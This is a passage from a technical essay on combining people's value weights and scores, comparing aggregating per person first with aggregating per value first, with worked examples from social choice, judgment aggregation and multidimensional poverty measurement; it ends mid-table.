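Giving people more say on the values they care about creates a similar temptation to exaggerate. Suppose person 2's weights were 0.4 for frankness and 0.6 for warmth, with the original scores. Person 2 would then prefer B by 1.2, person 1 would still prefer A by 0.4, and B would win by 0.4. If person 1 claimed to care only about frankness, their apparent preference for A would rise from 0.4 to 2, and A would win by 0.4.

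The same is true of people-first aggregation, since the totals are identical. Under plain values-first aggregation, a person also gains by overstating the weight of a value, but it must be one that favors their option in the *pooled* scores. This takes some knowledge of what other people think, whereas with value-specific say people need only look at their own scores. (In the case just described, A trails by 2 on both pooled values, so no false report about weights could help person 1.) Under any of these methods, people can also exaggerate the scores.

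Freeman and colleagues design rules that resist false reports about weights. For two people and two values, one rule adds three fixed "phantom" proposals for the weight of frankness (0, 0.5 and 1) to the two people's reports and takes the median of all five. Honest reports of 0.8 and 0.2 give a median of 0.5. If person 1 reports 1 instead of 0.8, the average of the two reports rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the median stays at 0.5. With three or more values, the separate medians generally don't sum to one, so the rules raise the phantoms until the medians do. Freeman and colleagues prove that nobody can bring the group's weights closer to their own by misreporting under these rules.

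This protection assumes that people want the group's weights to be close to their own, measured by the sum of the absolute differences. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of preferences. When a group is choosing between responses, someone who cares only about which response wins might still gain by lying. The median rules also generally produce group weights that differ from the plain averages. The totals in the calculation above then no longer cancel, and the gap between the two orders can return.

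### Research on value systems

A small field within AI research studies how to combine people's value systems. A value system consists of a person's scores, which the field calls interpretations, and the person's priorities among the values, which correspond to weights. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) pools the two parts in separate steps. Each step finds the group table closest to the individual tables, and an exponent $p$ controls how heavily large disagreements count. With $p = 1$, the result is a median. With $p = 2$, the paper proves that the result is the plain average, so multiplying the two pooled parts would give exactly the values-first total. As $p$ grows, the result moves toward the point that minimizes the largest single disagreement.

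No choice of $p$ can recover the covariance, because each step uses only the weights or only the scores. The method gives the same answer for any two groups with the same collection of weights and the same collection of scores, even if the weights and scores are paired differently across people.

The first of their two case studies uses a 2020 consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality that asked residents to divide 100 points among six energy policies and explain their choices. Other researchers had used the answers to estimate which values each resident considered relevant to each policy and how the resident ranked the values. For 795 residents, averaging puts cost-effectiveness first, nature and landscape second, and leadership, cooperation and self-determination tied for last. Aggregating with the extreme exponents loses nearly all the information about interpretations. The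 median marks no value as relevant to any policy, because even the most common link, between leadership and the policy of letting the municipality take charge, appears in only 45.2% of the individual tables. Minimizing the largest disagreement sets every entry to one half.

These data are a poor guide to how strongly weights and scores vary together in real populations. The estimation method ranks a value higher if it is relevant to policies that received many points, so each resident's ranking already depends on the same table of relevance. Treating the ranking and the table as separate inputs discards a connection that the method created.

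The second case study treats European countries as the individuals and uses religiosity and permissiveness as the values. Lera-Leri and colleagues set a country's weight for religiosity to the share of its citizens who consider religion important, and assign the remaining weight to permissiveness. The scores range from −1 to 1 and come from how religious and nonreligious citizens judge divorce and parenthood by same-sex couples. The paper lists the figures for 12 of the 34 countries, which is enough to compare the two orders of aggregation.

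For same-sex parenthood, the covariance is about −0.039 for religiosity and 0.042 for permissiveness. The people-first total is 0.124 and the values-first total is 0.121, so the order hardly matters. Countries with more religious citizens tend to give lower scores on both values, and this general disapproval cancels as described earlier.

The pooled scores for the separate values are much less stable. A plain average puts the religiosity score for same-sex parenthood at −0.03, but weighting each country by the share of its citizens who consider religion important lowers it to −0.13. The weighted average has a natural meaning here, since it counts religious citizens in proportion to their numbers, treating all countries as equally large. The plain average gives the 24% of Danes who consider religion important (score 0.25) as much influence as the 94% of Georgians who do (score −0.71).

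### The four friends

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues combine people's interpretations using a rule that takes some account of their weights. Each person's dissatisfaction with a pooled score is its distance from their own score, divided by one minus their weight for the value, then squared. Minimizing total dissatisfaction gives a weighted average in which each person's say is proportional to $1/(1-w_{ik})^2$. A person with a weight of 0.6 therefore gets four times as much say as a person with a weight of 0.2. Under the shares that reproduce the people-first total, they would get three times as much. Someone who gives a value almost no weight still has some influence over its score.

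The four friends' choice of transport shows what the different rules do. The first friend prefers the private car by 6 points overall, and the others prefer car sharing by 0.8, 3.2 and 6. Under plain averages, car sharing wins by 1.00 people-first. The values-first calculation looks like this:

| | Average weight | Average lead of car sharing | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.35 | 0 | 0.15 |
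| Tradition | 0.275 | 2 | −0.30 |
| Safety | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.4125 |

Multiplying the first two columns and adding the products gives car sharing a values-first lead of 0.7375. The covariances add 0.2625, which brings the people-first lead to 1. The order therefore changes the margin by about a quarter, but car sharing wins either way. Safety contributes most to the difference because the friend who cares least about it is also the one who thinks car sharing is far less safe, so the plain average gives that opinion more influence than it has in the friend's own judgment. Tradition partly offsets this, since the friend who cares most about tradition is the only one who thinks car sharing does worse on it.

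The rule of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues comes closer to the people-first result than the plain average does. For the private car's safety, the plain average is 3.5, their rule gives 3.05, and the shares that reproduce the people-first total give 3.0. If all four friends joined one agreement and added up the pooled scores using the agreement's weights, car sharing would win by about 1.08.

The friends might not all join one agreement, however, and allowing for this is the method's main contribution. Each person sets limits, called confidence bounds, on how far an agreement may move from their own weights and interpretations. People whose value systems are close enough connect to one another, adjust step by step, and end up in groups with separate agreements. For 876 participants in the Dutch consultation, the tightest bounds tested produced 45 groups and the loosest produced one. An intermediate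 setting produced eight groups that disagree sharply. One ranks becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands first, and another ranks it last. Among 36 European countries, the intermediate setting produced two groups, a mostly eastern one that leans toward religiosity and a mostly western one that leans toward permissiveness.

In both studies, the group agreements generally match people's own value systems better than a single agreement does. Some of this improvement is automatic, since a separate group for each person would match perfectly. A system that needs one target for everybody would still have to combine the groups.

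### Close tables and close decisions

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that their bounds implement a principle called minimal decision divergence, which they take from Abia Alonso and colleagues. The principle starts from the idea that a consensus on values does not guarantee a consensus on the decisions derived from them. An aggregation method should therefore keep the group's decisions as similar as possible to those each member's own value system would produce. When residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget, for example, this would mean comparing the projects each resident's values would fund with those the pooled values would fund. Abia Alonso and colleagues propose measuring the distance between value systems by this kind of divergence, and leave building an aggregation method that minimizes it to future work.

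Confidence bounds limit the distance between tables. That distance is easier to compute, but limiting it cannot guarantee similar decisions. Suppose two people have weights of 0.55 and 0.45, in opposite order, and each thinks A leads by 0.95 on the value they care about more and trails by 1.05 on the other. Both prefer A by 0.05. The plain averages of their weights and scores favor B by 0.05, even though the averaged weights differ from each person's own by only 0.05. Smaller numbers can produce the same reversal within any bounds, however tight, unless the bounds force people to have identical weights or identical scores.

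If a group is choosing between two options and measures divergence by how many members would have decided otherwise, it minimizes divergence by picking the option that most members prefer overall. In this case the principle, taken literally, leads to a people-first majority vote, which doesn't use pooled scores or pooled weights.

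## Voting on each value and voting on the whole

Shared value weights guarantee that the two orders agree when a group averages scores. They do not guarantee it when the group counts votes. Suppose five people compare options X and Y on three equally important values, and each person prefers the option that does better on more of them:

| | Frankness | Warmth | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
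| Person 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| Person 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Person 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| Person 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Person 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y | X |

People-first voting picks X by 3 to 2, but values-first voting picks Y by 3 to 2 on every value. The group therefore doesn't need to decide how to combine the values.

Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. According to Drutman's *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt devised it in 1976 and named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had warned of the problems that arise when one contest mixes several issues. Their example has two parties, three issues and four groups of voters. One group, with 40% of the electorate, sides with one party on every issue. The other three groups, with 20% each, side with the other party on two of the three issues,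 and that party wins the election.

### Lost margins

Y wins 9 of the 15 cells in the table. If the group gave one point for each cell, Y would win in either order, as additivity requires. Under majority voting, the two orders disagree because margins are discarded. Persons 1, 2 and 3 prefer X by only 2 values to 1, while persons 4 and 5 prefer Y by 3 to 0, but each person casts one vote.

Values-first voting also discards margins. Suppose the people and values in the table are swapped, so that three people judge five values. Each person finds Y better on three of the five values and so prefers Y. But X wins three of the values by 2 to 1, while Y wins the other two by 3 to 0. If the group picks the option that wins more values, it picks X, which nobody prefers overall. Y has 9 of the 15 cells here too, so neither order of voting reliably picks the option with more cells.

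The strict form of the paradox, where the overall loser wins on every value, is rare. According to *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, it cannot happen with two issues, and with three its probability stays below 2% in large electorates. Milder conflicts are much more common. With three people and three values, the option most people favor differs from the one that wins on most values in 72 of the 512 possible tables of votes (14%). If every pattern of votes is equally likely, the figure rises to about 23% in a large group. Real opinions are less evenly balanced, and a clearly popular option usually wins by both methods.

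Some groups can also mix the options. A city council that votes on three measures could take X's position on one and Y's on the others. With the votes in the table, any package that includes one of X's positions loses by 3 to 2 to the same package with Y's position in its place. Y's full package loses by 3 to 2 to X's, so every possible package loses to some other one. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) shows that determining whether any package is unbeaten is co-NP-hard, so probably no method is fast for every large set of issues.

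### The discursive dilemma

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found a similar conflict in courts, where the law fixes how the parts determine the whole. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, a defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it. Three judges accept this rule but disagree about the case:

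| | Contract forbade the action | Defendant did it | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The court cannot adopt all three majority views without contradicting the law. Under the premise-based procedure, a values-first order, it votes on the two conditions and derives the verdict, so the defendant is liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a people-first order, it counts the judges' individual verdicts, so the defendant is not liable. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) quotes Kornhauser and Sager's admission that they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed". The philosopher Philip Pettit later named the problem the "discursive dilemma", because any group that tries to base its decisions on reasons can face it.

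In a large group, very small shifts of opinion can greatly change how likely the problem is. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, supposes that each person independently accepts both conditions, only one of them, or neither. If the four combinations are equally likely, the majority views contradict one another about 25% of the time. Raising the chance of accepting both from 25% to 26%, and lowering the chance of accepting neither to 24%, makes a contradiction 61% likely among 1,501 people. Each condition then has expected support of 51%, but only 26% of people are expected to accept both.

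Numerical judgments can conflict in the same way. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Their average estimates of 103 thousand euros per worker and 30 million workers imply a GDP of 3,090 billion euros, but their GDP estimates average about 3,016 billion. The difference is the covariance between their estimates of the two factors, just as it was for weights and scores. Medians conflict too, since the median estimates of the two factors imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion.

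### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit (2002) proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting, and many stronger theorems followed. Dietrich and List's 2026 version covers both yes-or-no answers and numbers. It applies whenever some set of three or more answers is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one of them is dropped. The court case meets this condition because "yes, yes, not liable" is inconsistent under the law, but any two of those answers are compatible.

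For such problems, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- The group's judgments are always consistent.
- All members count equally.
- When the group splits between two sets of answers, the rule doesn't favor either set in advance.
- The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question.
- The group keeps its view if one more member adopts it.

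A court could try to get around the conditions by accepting a claim only when all its judges accept it. Its judgments would always be consistent, since the judges all find the defendant liable exactly when they all accept both conditions for liability. But one judge could block a "yes", while blocking a "no" would take all three, so the rule favors "no". When the claims have richer logical connections, even this kind of rule fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2007 theorem that if the group must also respect unanimous answers to each question, the only rule left is dictatorship, in which the group adopts one member's judgments whatever the others think. Arrow's theorem about rankings is a special case of this theorem.

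The premise-based procedure violates the condition that each answer depends only on votes about that question, because the verdict depends on votes about the premises. The conclusion-based procedure produces no group view on the premises.

A group can keep all the conditions except the first if its members can be ordered from strictest to most lenient, with a more lenient rater never giving a lower score on any value. With an odd number of people, the same person is then in the middle on every question. Dietrich and List point out that taking the median of each column reproduces that person's entire row, which is consistent. The judges in the court example can't be ordered this way, because judge 2 is more willing than judge 3 to accept one condition and less willing to accept the other.

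### Reasons against conclusions

The premise-based procedure gives the group reasons it can state. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a court that finds the defendant not liable has to explain which condition failed, but most of the judges think the contract forbade the action and most think the defendant did it, so a majority would reject any explanation. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, connect this with Pettit's case for deliberative democracy. Citizens can contest a decision by questioning its premises only if the premises are public, and the conclusion-based procedure keeps them private. The conclusion-based procedure also lets voters ignore the agreed criteria. Bovens and Rabinowicz's main example is a university department voting on whether a colleague deserves tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. A professor who cares only about research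 can cast an overall vote on that basis without anybody noticing.

The premise-based procedure, however, can impose a conclusion that every member rejects. List gives a case in which a conclusion requires three conditions. Each of three people thinks a different condition fails, so each condition passes by 2 to 1 and the group accepts a conclusion that all three reject. This violates the Pareto principle, as in the sideways table, even though all three people agree on the rule that links the conditions to the conclusion.

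The result also depends on what counts as a premise. Suppose a response is acceptable if it is either frank or tactful, and also either brief or well organized. One person finds it frank and brief, a second finds it tactful and well organized, and a third finds it none of these. Each quality fails by 2 to 1, so the response is rejected if people vote on the four qualities. It is accepted if they vote on the two broader requirements, because two of the three people think it meets both. Bovens and Rabinowicz call this instability, and the conclusion-based procedure avoids it. Values-first averages had a similar weakness, since splitting a value into narrower ones could change the winner.

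The premise-based procedure is also vulnerable to strategic voting. Judge 2 thinks the defendant is not liable, but the procedure will give the opposite verdict. By falsely denying that the contract forbade the action, judge 2 can change the majority on that condition and get the preferred verdict. Dietrich and List say that the procedure is immune to manipulation on the premises, in the sense that nobody can bring the group's view of a *premise* closer to their own by lying about it, but judge 2 cares about the verdict. A conclusion-based vote gives judge 2 no reason to lie.

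How much these objections matter depends on whom the group answers to. Judges are supposed to apply the law, and litigants in later cases need to know how the court reads it. Friends choosing a car for themselves don't have to give anyone consistent reasons for their choice, and it would be strange to overrule all of them.

### Which procedure finds the truth

If the question has a correct answer, the procedures can be compared by how often they find it. Bovens and Rabinowicz start from the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which applies when each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right about a yes-or-no question, and voters' errors are independent. A majority is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

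They apply this to the tenure decision, assuming each voter is as likely to be right about teaching as about research. Whenever most voters are right about both, a majority is right about each, but a majority can be right about each without most voters being right about both. The premise-based procedure is therefore at least as good as voting on the whole at reaching the truth for the right reasons, meaning without a mistake about either premise. The comparison is less one-sided if any correct decision counts, because a group can rightly reject a candidate after misjudging which requirement the candidate failed.

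Suppose each voter is right about a premise 60% of the time, and each candidate has an independent 50% chance of meeting each requirement. Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas then give the following results:

| | Premise-based, correct | Conclusion-based, correct | Premise-based, right reasons | Conclusion-based, right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters | 71% | 73% | 42% | 30% |
| 101 voters | 98% | 75% | 96% | under 1% |

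With three voters, the conclusion-based procedure is slightly more likely to reach the right decision. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that this happens when groups are small, voters are not very competent and few candidates qualify. The advantage here comes mostly from rejecting more candidates. Only a quarter of these candidates deserve tenure, so a dean who rejected everyone would be right 75% of the time, more often than either procedure.

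With 101 voters, it almost always rejects a deserving candidate, because each voter supports tenure only if they judge both teaching and research correctly, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). List shows that this problem persists in groups of any size unless voters' accuracy on each premise exceeds the square root of one half, about 71%. With five premises, they must be right about each one at least 87% of the time. Below the required accuracy, if all the premises are true, a larger group becomes nearly certain to accept every premise but reject the conclusion.

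These results assume that voters' errors are independent, but people who read the same news or talk to one another often make the same mistakes. Dietrich and List allow for shared influences, including evidence that misleads most of the group. Larger groups still do better on questions where voters are competent more often than not, but their accuracy doesn't approach certainty, because adding votes can't correct an error that most people share. This limits how accurate the premise-based procedure can be, but it isn't a reason to prefer the conclusion-based one.

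A bigger limitation for value judgments is that the theorems assume there is a correct answer and an agreed rule for getting from the premises to the conclusion. Whether a response is accurate is usually a question of fact, but whether it is warm enough may not be. People with different value weights also disagree about the rule itself. Dietrich and List's framework can treat the choice of rule as another question for the group to vote on, much as values-first aggregation pools the weights separately. But if weights express what people care about, that question may have no correct answer.

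### Rankings on each value

With three or more options, even comparing each pair by counting the values on which each option wins can fail to identify a best option. Suppose everyone ranks the options, from best to worst, ABC on frankness, BCA on warmth, and CAB on accuracy. Then A beats B on two values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so every option loses to another even though everyone agrees on all three rankings.

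Cycles of this sort usually come from disagreement between people. The political theorist David Miller proposed a values-first remedy, arguing that people's overall rankings clash because each ranking mixes several issues, such as economic growth, employment and the environment in the case of industrial policy. On a single issue, people are more likely to see the options as lying along one line and to prefer those closer to their favorite point. Such rankings are called single-peaked, and majority voting on them doesn't produce cycles.

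In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List accepts Miller's claim but finds that the difficulty returns when the group combines the values into one overall ranking. List uses a weak version of the Pareto principle, under which the group must rank one option above another if everyone does so *on every value*. List also requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two on each value. With three or more options and at least two values, any rule that meets these conditions and always produces a consistent ranking makes one value dominant. If everyone prefers A to B on the dominant value, the group must rank A above B, however people rank them on the other values.

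The proof begins with cases where everyone ranks the options the same way on a given value. Identical rankings are single-peaked whatever their order, so the ranking on each value can be anything, whatever the others are. The values can therefore be treated as voters, and Arrow's theorem implies that one of them must be a dictator. List then extends the conclusion to cases where people disagree.

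A group can deal with this by ranking the values in order of importance. It takes a majority vote on the most important value and uses the next one only to break ties. That avoids giving one person all the power, and it may be acceptable if people agree on the order. List cites research on elections suggesting that parties often compete more over which issues matter most than over the best policy on each issue. But without single-peakedness, one person's ranking on one value decides every strict comparison.

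### What scores have to make comparable

Scores help only if the differences between them mean something. Dietrich and List give the example of experts who estimate an earthquake's severity. If the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale is arbitrary, so is the average of their estimates. Averaging temperatures is safe, because converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit before or after averaging gives the same result. A median requires only an order from low to high, so a group can take the median of letter grades. Its members must still share a scale, because the median grade has no clear meaning if one person's B is what another calls a C.

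Aggregating a table of people and values requires comparisons both across people and across values. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* (List, 2004) describes each person's welfare by several numerical functions, one for each dimension of welfare. Under conditions like Arrow's, too little comparability across people leads to dictatorship by one person, and too little across dimensions leads to dominance by one dimension. Neither kind of comparability is enough alone, but with enough of both, a range of other rules becomes possible.

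In the score table, where the dimensions are values, both orders need both of these comparisons, but at different steps. People-first aggregation starts by comparing values within each person's row, then compares people when it combines their overall judgments. Values-first aggregation starts by comparing people within each column, then uses an exchange rate between values to combine the results.

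In the example of the four friends choosing a car, this can reverse the result. Car sharing led by an average of 1 point per person, but the first friend preferred the private car by 6. If that friend tends to use a narrow part of the scale, so that each of their points should count double, the private car wins by an average of 0.5 points.

Different rules require different comparisons between people. Summing scores requires people's gains and losses to be comparable, while a rule based on the worst-off person requires their levels to be comparable, so that a 2 from one person is lower than a 3 from another. Pairwise votes require no such comparison, because they count a slight preference and a strong one equally.

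## Inequality that value-by-value pooling cannot detect

Economists who measure poverty have studied the order of aggregation directly. The cells in their tables describe people's lives, not people's ratings of an option. As in the earlier deprivation table, a higher number means more deprivation, up to a maximum of 1. Compare two societies of two people:

| | Concentrated: health | Concentrated: education | Spread out: health | Spread out: education |
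|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the concentrated society, person 1 lacks both health and education and person 2 lacks neither. In the other society, each person lacks a different one. In both societies, one of the two people lacks health and one lacks education. A procedure that first pools each value across people, without regard to who they are, therefore gets the same two figures for both societies and must rank them as equal, however it combines those figures.

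A people-first procedure can give the two societies different scores. It might average each person's row, square the result so that severe deprivation counts for more, and then average across people. The concentrated society then scores 0.5 and the other 0.25. Without the squaring, both would score 0.5.

*On procedures for measuring deprivation and living standards of societies* (Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu, 2007) shows that this problem affects a class of measures that includes the Human Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme used to rank countries. The paper credits the philosopher Thomas Pogge with earlier examples.

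### An impossibility result

Perhaps a cleverer way of pooling the columns could avoid the problem. For instance, it might treat people differently within each column but still treat them alike overall. Pattanaik and colleagues prove that this cannot work if the procedure is to meet three conditions:

- **Anonymity:** if two people exchange their entire rows, the society's overall deprivation stays the same.
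- **Non-invariance:** in at least one table, overall deprivation changes when two people exchange their levels of a single attribute and everything else stays the same.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if pooled deprivation rises for at least one attribute and falls for none, overall deprivation rises.

No values-first procedure satisfies all three. To see why, suppose that one did.

1. By non-invariance, there are two tables that differ only because persons 1 and 2 have exchanged their levels of some attribute, say health, and that the procedure does not rank as equal.
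2. The other columns are the same in both tables, so their pooled figures are the same too. The pooled health figures must differ, since otherwise the tables would tie. Call the table with the higher figure T and the other one T′.
3. Now change the other columns, in the same way in both tables, so that persons 1 and 2 are alike on everything except health. The health columns have not changed, so T still has the higher pooled health figure. By positive responsiveness, T is more deprived than T′.
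4. But persons 1 and 2 now differ only in health, so exchanging their health levels amounts to exchanging their entire rows. Anonymity says that T and T′ are equally deprived, which is a contradiction.

The proof doesn't assume continuity, and it allows a different pooling rule for each attribute. It also needs only a ranking from less to more deprived, which helps with attributes like health that are hard to measure more finely.

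Without positive responsiveness, pooling by attribute first could reproduce any people-first rule, because the pooled figures could encode who lacks what. For example, the figure for an attribute could be 0 if neither of two people lacks it, 1 if only person 2 does, 2 if only person 1 does and 3 if both do. The second step could then reconstruct the table and apply the rule. But when person 1 lacks both attributes the figures are 2 and 2, and when person 2 lacks both they are 1 and 1. Anonymity requires these cases to tie, while positive responsiveness ranks the first as worse. The encoding therefore works only if a higher pooled figure for health no longer means that the society is more deprived in health.

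### Whether concentration should matter

Non-invariance asks for very little. It requires only that one exchange, in one table, make some difference, and it doesn't say in which direction.

The usual argument for a direction is that deprivation is worse when it falls on someone who is already deprived. Some attributes also partly make up for each other, as nourishment and protection from the cold do in an example from Pattanaik and colleagues. Cold harms a malnourished person more than a well-fed one, so shifting exposure from the first to the second reduces the total harm and helps the person who is worse off.

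Other attributes might be complements, which are worth more together. Schooling and a long life may be an example, since a longer life leaves more time to use an education. Spreading deprivation out would then help the worse-off person but lose some of the benefit of having both attributes together, and it is unclear which effect should outweigh the other. Pattanaik and Xu (2021), in *Measurement of individual and social well-being*, say that they cannot think of plausible examples of complements among the attributes of well-being. Even if some exist, anyone who rejects non-invariance must believe that the two effects cancel exactly in every possible table.

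Anonymity is easier to dispute. For example, it is unsuitable for a measure meant to give extra weight to deprivation among women or members of a lower caste.

### What agreement between the orders costs

A people-first measure that responds to concentration cannot always agree with a values-first one. In *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework*, Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu (2003) find that the two orders always agree only under "extremely stringent conditions". According to Pattanaik and colleagues (2007), if both orders use functions of a similar form and meet some mild conditions, they agree only when the measure is the plain sum of all the cells. Power means with a shared exponent also give the same result in either order, so those conditions evidently exclude transforming the scores before adding them.

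Mongin and Pivato's theorem allows such transformations but leads to the same difficulty. Under its conditions, any ranking that both orders can produce is given by a sum with one term for each cell. If the ranking is also anonymous, the terms in a column must use the same function for everyone, up to a constant. Exchanging two people's entries in that column then leaves the sum unchanged. So any anonymous ranking on which the orders agree ranks the concentrated society and the spread-out one equally.

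The Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, which the UNDP has published since 2010, shows the trade-off in practice. Apart from details of scaling, it takes a geometric mean across people for each of health, education and income, and then a geometric mean of the three results. The order therefore makes no difference. With two people and two attributes, measured as achievements so that higher is better, it works like this:

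| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Advantages spread out | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Advantages concentrated | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.60 |

The average achievement is 0.65 in every row, so the index penalizes inequality within each attribute, but it adds no further penalty when the same person comes last in both.

### A reversal with equal weights

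Averaging across attributes and judging a society by its worst-off member reversed a ranking earlier, even though everyone had the same value weights. Here is a starker case, using achievements. In one society each person has one attribute and lacks the other, and in the second everyone has 0.2 of both:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | People-first | Values-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute each | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
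| A little of both | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the society with one attribute each, people-first aggregation averages each row to 0.5, so the worst-off person has 0.5. Values-first aggregation takes the lowest figure in each column, which is 0 for both values. This society therefore wins under people-first aggregation but loses under values-first aggregation. If the row averages are the people's own overall judgments, both people prefer this society, so values-first aggregation violates the Pareto principle even though everyone has the same weights.

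With this pair of rules, the people-first result is never lower than the values-first result. Each person's score on an attribute is at least the lowest score anyone has on it, so each person's average across attributes, including the worst-off person's, is at least the average of those lowest scores.

Minkowski's inequality generalizes the point to other power means. If the group combines people with exponent $p$ and values with a larger exponent $q$, then for any table of positive scores

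$$M_p^{\text{people}}\big(M_q^{\text{values}}(s)\big) \;\ge\; M_q^{\text{values}}\big(M_p^{\text{people}}(s)\big).$$

The left side is the people-first result. The exponent for people is lower, so the group score penalizes inequality between people more than imbalance between values. Combining the values first lets a person's high scores make up for their low ones before the stricter rule applies. If the rule for values is stricter, the inequality between the two results reverses, which is why the earlier table with geometric means across values and plain averages across people gave 4.5 people-first and 4.74 values-first.

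When people have different value weights, the gap between the orders can go in either direction, because a covariance can be positive or negative. Here the gap's direction is fixed, but its size varies from table to table, which can reverse a ranking. With the minimum and the average, the gap is zero when the same person is worst off on every attribute. It is 0.5 in the society where each person has one attribute and nobody is worst off on both. So the values-first order tends to rate societies too low when disadvantages are spread across people, at least for someone who thinks one attribute can make up for another.

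### Reasons to start with the columns

The economist James Tobin used the term specific egalitarianism for the view that certain goods, such as health care, housing and education, should not go to people according to their income. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, contrast this good-by-good view with one that considers everything a person has. On the good-by-good view, moving some housing from a person with more of it to a person with less is an improvement even if the recipient has more of everything else.

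This supports the values-first ranking in the last example. A society where one person has no health care has failed that person, even if their education is excellent. The view gives less support to treating concentrated and spread-out deprivation as equally bad, because someone can want each good distributed equally and still think it worse if the same person misses out on all of them.

The other main defense, mentioned earlier, is that separate surveys may be the only data available. But such surveys show little about how many people have several problems at once. If 30% of people are in poor health and 20% have no schooling, the share with both problems could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Pattanaik and colleagues therefore want countries to collect data on all the attributes for the same individuals.

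### Own trade-offs and having more of everything

People-first measures can be anonymous and respond to concentration, as the squared averages do. But that example applied the same formula to every row. If people weigh the attributes differently and the measure uses their own weights, exchanging two rows can change both people's overall judgments. Suppose achievements run from 0 to 10, person 1 gives health a weight of 0.8 and education 0.2, and person 2 has the opposite weights:

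| | Allocation 1 (health, education) | Own judgment | Allocation 2 (health, education) | Own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 7, 2 | 6 | 3, 8 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 2, 7 | 6 | 8, 3 | 4 |

Allocation 2 takes the two bundles in allocation 1, adds a point of health and a point of education to each, and swaps who gets them. Anyone who thinks that more is better and that it doesn't matter who gets which bundle should prefer allocation 2. The values-first averages are also higher for allocation 2, at 5.5 versus 4.5. Yet both people prefer allocation 1. Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that this conflict with the Pareto principle can arise whenever two people have different preferences.

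It also affects judgments about who is better off, which a group needs if it wants to help the worst-off. Amartya Sen and the philosopher John Rawls both suggested that some of these judgments are easy, because a person who has more of everything is clearly better off. This is called dominance. It seems to require no agreement about weights, but together with respect for people's own trade-offs it leads in a circle:

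1. Person 1 with (3, 8) is better off than person 2 with (2, 7), because person 1 has more of both.
2. Person 2 is better off with (2, 7) than with (8, 3), by person 2's own weights.
3. Person 2 with (8, 3) is better off than person 1 with (7, 2), because person 2 has more of both.
4. Person 1 is better off with (7, 2) than with (3, 8), by person 1's own weights.

*Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey, 2006) proves that a consistent ranking can respect both principles for all bundles only if everybody ranks the bundles in the same way. *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion from a weaker assumption, "minimal relativism", which requires only some respect for differences between people's evaluations. *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (Pattanaik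 and Xu, 2008) explains that dominance and minimal relativism cannot both hold if the ranking is transitive and continuous.

The same structure appears in ordinary choices. The 2008 paper uses an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, in which a buyer always prefers a car that is both more comfortable and more stylish. When the two qualities conflict, the buyer cares more about comfort in a Mercedes and more about style in a Bentley. If these preferences are continuous, they also form a cycle.

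Everyone would rather have (3, 8) than (2, 7), which is why dominance seems obvious. But this preference compares two bundles for the same person, so it doesn't settle whether person 1 with the larger bundle is better off than person 2 with the smaller one. Person 1 has mostly education and wants mostly health, while person 2 has nearly the mix they want. *Liberal resourcism* (2013) raises the same problem for philosophical theories that measure advantage by people's resources but let each person's own conception of a good life decide which resources are best for them.

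### Transfers from those who have more

An egalitarian may want to go further and redistribute. Taking something from a person who has more of everything and giving it to a person who has less looks like an improvement, provided that the giver still has more afterward. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that this principle conflicts with the Pareto principle too. Here is an example with amounts of two goods and the same weights as before:

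| | Person 1 has | Person 2 has | Own judgments (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 1 | 13, 10 | 8.2, 10.6 |
| Q: P after a transfer to person 1 | 11, 5 | 12, 6 | 9.8, 7.2 |
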